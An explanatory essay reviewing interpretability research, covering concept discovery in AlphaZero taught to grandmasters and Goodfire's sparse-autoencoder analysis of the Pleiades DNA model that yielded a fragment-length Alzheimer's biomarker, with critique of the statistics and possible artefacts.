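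AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore lines of play. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from these numbers, although AlphaZero had never trained on a human game.

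Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, which means a weighted sum of the numbers that is higher when the concept is present. Their method works like this:

1. They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
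2. From the search, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several worse ones, and recorded the activations after each move.
3. They looked for a direction v that separates the preferred line from the worse ones:

   minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred line and a worse one. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights in v, sets most of them to zero. If all the weights were zero, the condition would hold trivially, so a working version also has to require some minimum difference.
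4. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild v from patterns in the activations for human games, and then for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.
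6. They searched for other positions where the same direction separates good play from bad, and used these as puzzles.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017). The concepts therefore cover only a small part of what AlphaZero does, and the method leaves out, by design, anything that another program couldn't learn from examples. The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with human games, so it could count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but rarely get to use it.

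In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, let a black pawn chase it away, and then retreated to e3. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing.

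In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two puzzles may not be clear. They can relate the concept to known ones, such as gaining space, but they can't define it in a sentence. People have to learn it from examples, much as the early version of AlphaZero did.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

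Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They weren't told which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
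|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. But Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters might have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong in this test. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less prone to it because they routinely look for unusual moves.

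Their own experiment with early versions of AlphaZero is a reason to take the possibility seriously. Versions trained on a concept's positions improved more than versions trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions, so some of what the puzzles teach is general. To separate this general learning from learning the concept, one could give each grandmaster final puzzles on concepts they had studied and on concepts that only the others had studied. If they improved equally on both, they hadn't learned the particular concepts.

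The statistics also look too favorable. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But even if the 13 changes were as similar as the published counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. That would still be hard to explain by chance alone, but it is much weaker evidence. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

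Outsiders can check part of this work. The puzzles from the human experiment are public, so anyone can analyse them with a chess engine. AlphaZero's code and games are not public, but researchers could try the method on Lc0, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

A chess engine can confirm within minutes that a surprising move is good, but there is no comparable way to check a surprising claim about a disease. A project by Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente illustrates this difference.

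Prima Mente developed Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA sequences and on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that helps control which genes are active. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reports high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. For Alzheimer's, a classifier built on Pleiades uses DNA fragments circulating in a person's blood. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of signals the model might be using before it could validate any experimentally.

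Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of them active at once. *PairSAE* (2026), a paper on protein-structure models, gives a common form:

h = σ(Ex + b₁), x̂ = Dh + b₂.

The activations are x, the strengths of the features are h, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from h. Training adjusts the other terms so that x̂ stays close to x while most of h stays at zero. For example, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder that turns 2,560 activations for each amino acid in a protein into 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active. A single activation often mixes several biological properties, and researchers hope that each feature represents only one.

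Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes the analysis:

1. The team trained probes, small models that try to predict a known property from the activations. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its place in the genome less well. This showed which information was present in Pleiades, not whether the disease classifier used it.
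2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and estimated how sensitive the disease prediction was to each feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. They built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. It started with seven measures, such as the average length, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. The team kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data.

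The hypothesis is that fragment lengths in certain regions of the genome differ in people with Alzheimer's, and especially that very short fragments are associated with the disease. The team had expected methylation to matter most. News coverage, such as that in the biotechnology outlet GEN, had instead emphasized how Pleiades identifies the brain and immune cells the fragments came from.

### Results in 25 other people

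The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of them with Alzheimer's. The team tested the simple classifier on 25 people from a different study, OPTIMA, and measured its AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person with Alzheimer's a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measures used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
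|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length held up in independent data, in that its interval excludes 0.5, but with so few people the true value could be from barely useful to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so the claim that length generalizes better needs more evidence. If the true value is 0.78, a standard approximation suggests that a study of 100 patients and 100 other people would narrow the interval to about 0.72 to 0.84.

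Goodfire also tested the final classifier on data from a Parkinson's study, where it scored 0.51, and suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that fails on samples from any new laboratory would also score about 0.5. To distinguish between these explanations, the team would need to test the classifier on Alzheimer's patients' samples processed the same way as the Parkinson's samples.

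Goodfire describes the result more modestly in its research report than on its promotional page, and the modest description fits the evidence better. The report calls the result an early proof of concept, lists its limitations and says that validation in larger groups is under way. The page, *Life Sciences*, calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

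### Artefacts, baselines and coverage

A feature can be real in the model and still reflect an accident of how the data were collected. Suppose patients' blood samples usually waited longer in a clinic before freezing than everyone else's, and DNA kept breaking down in the meantime. Fragment length would then predict the diagnosis even if it had nothing to do with the disease. The team reduced this risk by ranking each measure within a person, which cancels out changes that affect all regions alike but not those that affect some regions more than others. Goodfire states that interpretability can't distinguish biology from problems in data collection.

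In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), Fazl Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when something is wrong. By that standard, the Alzheimer's analysis is still useful even if its hypothesis fails, because it gives doctors a specific reason to ask how long the blood had been standing, which the classifier's accuracy alone would not.

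The method can create artefacts too. The developer chooses how many features an autoencoder has, and a different number may divide the same activations differently. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites work by Patrick Leask and colleagues titled "Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis". Descriptions of features can also be plausible but wrong, and in the enzyme study GPT-5 agents wrote them for all 16,384 features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore turns each label into a prediction that could fail. A feature labelled "binds zinc", for instance, should be active in zinc-binding proteins that the labelling model never received, and inactive in similar proteins that don't bind zinc. Goodfire had an easier task, because software can measure a fragment's length directly.

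Simpler methods may also work as well. The same Boltz-1 paper notes that sparse autoencoders tend to perform worse than linear probes, although a probe can only look for a property someone has already thought of. In the Alzheimer's project, the final classifier doesn't use Pleiades. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment lengths, so someone could have compared length, methylation and cell type directly and reached the same result without examining a model's internals.

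That is easy to say in hindsight, since according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied fragment lengths to Alzheimer's. Goodfire describes the method's contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning it helps scientists decide what to test first. One success can't establish that. A fair trial would cover many diseases, have specialists rank possible signals before anyone examines a model, and count how many tests each approach needs to find a signal that holds up in new patients.

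An explanation may also leave out much of the model. Nine features account for most of the disease classifier's performance, but Pleiades has many other uses, and even this classifier depends partly on other features. A similar AUROC also doesn't prove that the simple classifier works the same way as the original, because the two could be right about different patients. Comparing their scores patient by patient would be a stricter test.

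### From a feature to a scientific finding

An internal feature becomes a scientific finding when it leads to a prediction that people can test without the model, and the prediction holds. For fragment length, the work could proceed like this:

1. Find out whether the classifier depends on length. Researchers could fix the nine features at their average values, do the same with nine unrelated features of similar strength, and compare how much the predictions change. They could also shorten the fragments in the input and leave the methylation pattern as it was.
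2. Write down the prediction, including the 11 measures, their weights and the score that counts as positive, before collecting new data.
3. Test it on several hundred new people. Staff who don't know the diagnoses should collect, store and sequence all the samples in the same way. The comparison should include age, existing protein tests and the plain average fragment length.
4. Experiment on the biology. For example, researchers could damage neurons in a laboratory dish in ways that resemble Alzheimer's and measure whether they release shorter fragments from the predicted regions than healthy neurons do.

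A blood test only has to pass the third step to be useful. Any claim that Alzheimer's changes how DNA breaks up has to pass the fourth, and a negative result there would not settle whether the short fragments come from other cells, such as immune cells. The first step tests only the model, so a hypothesis that fails it could still be true of patients.
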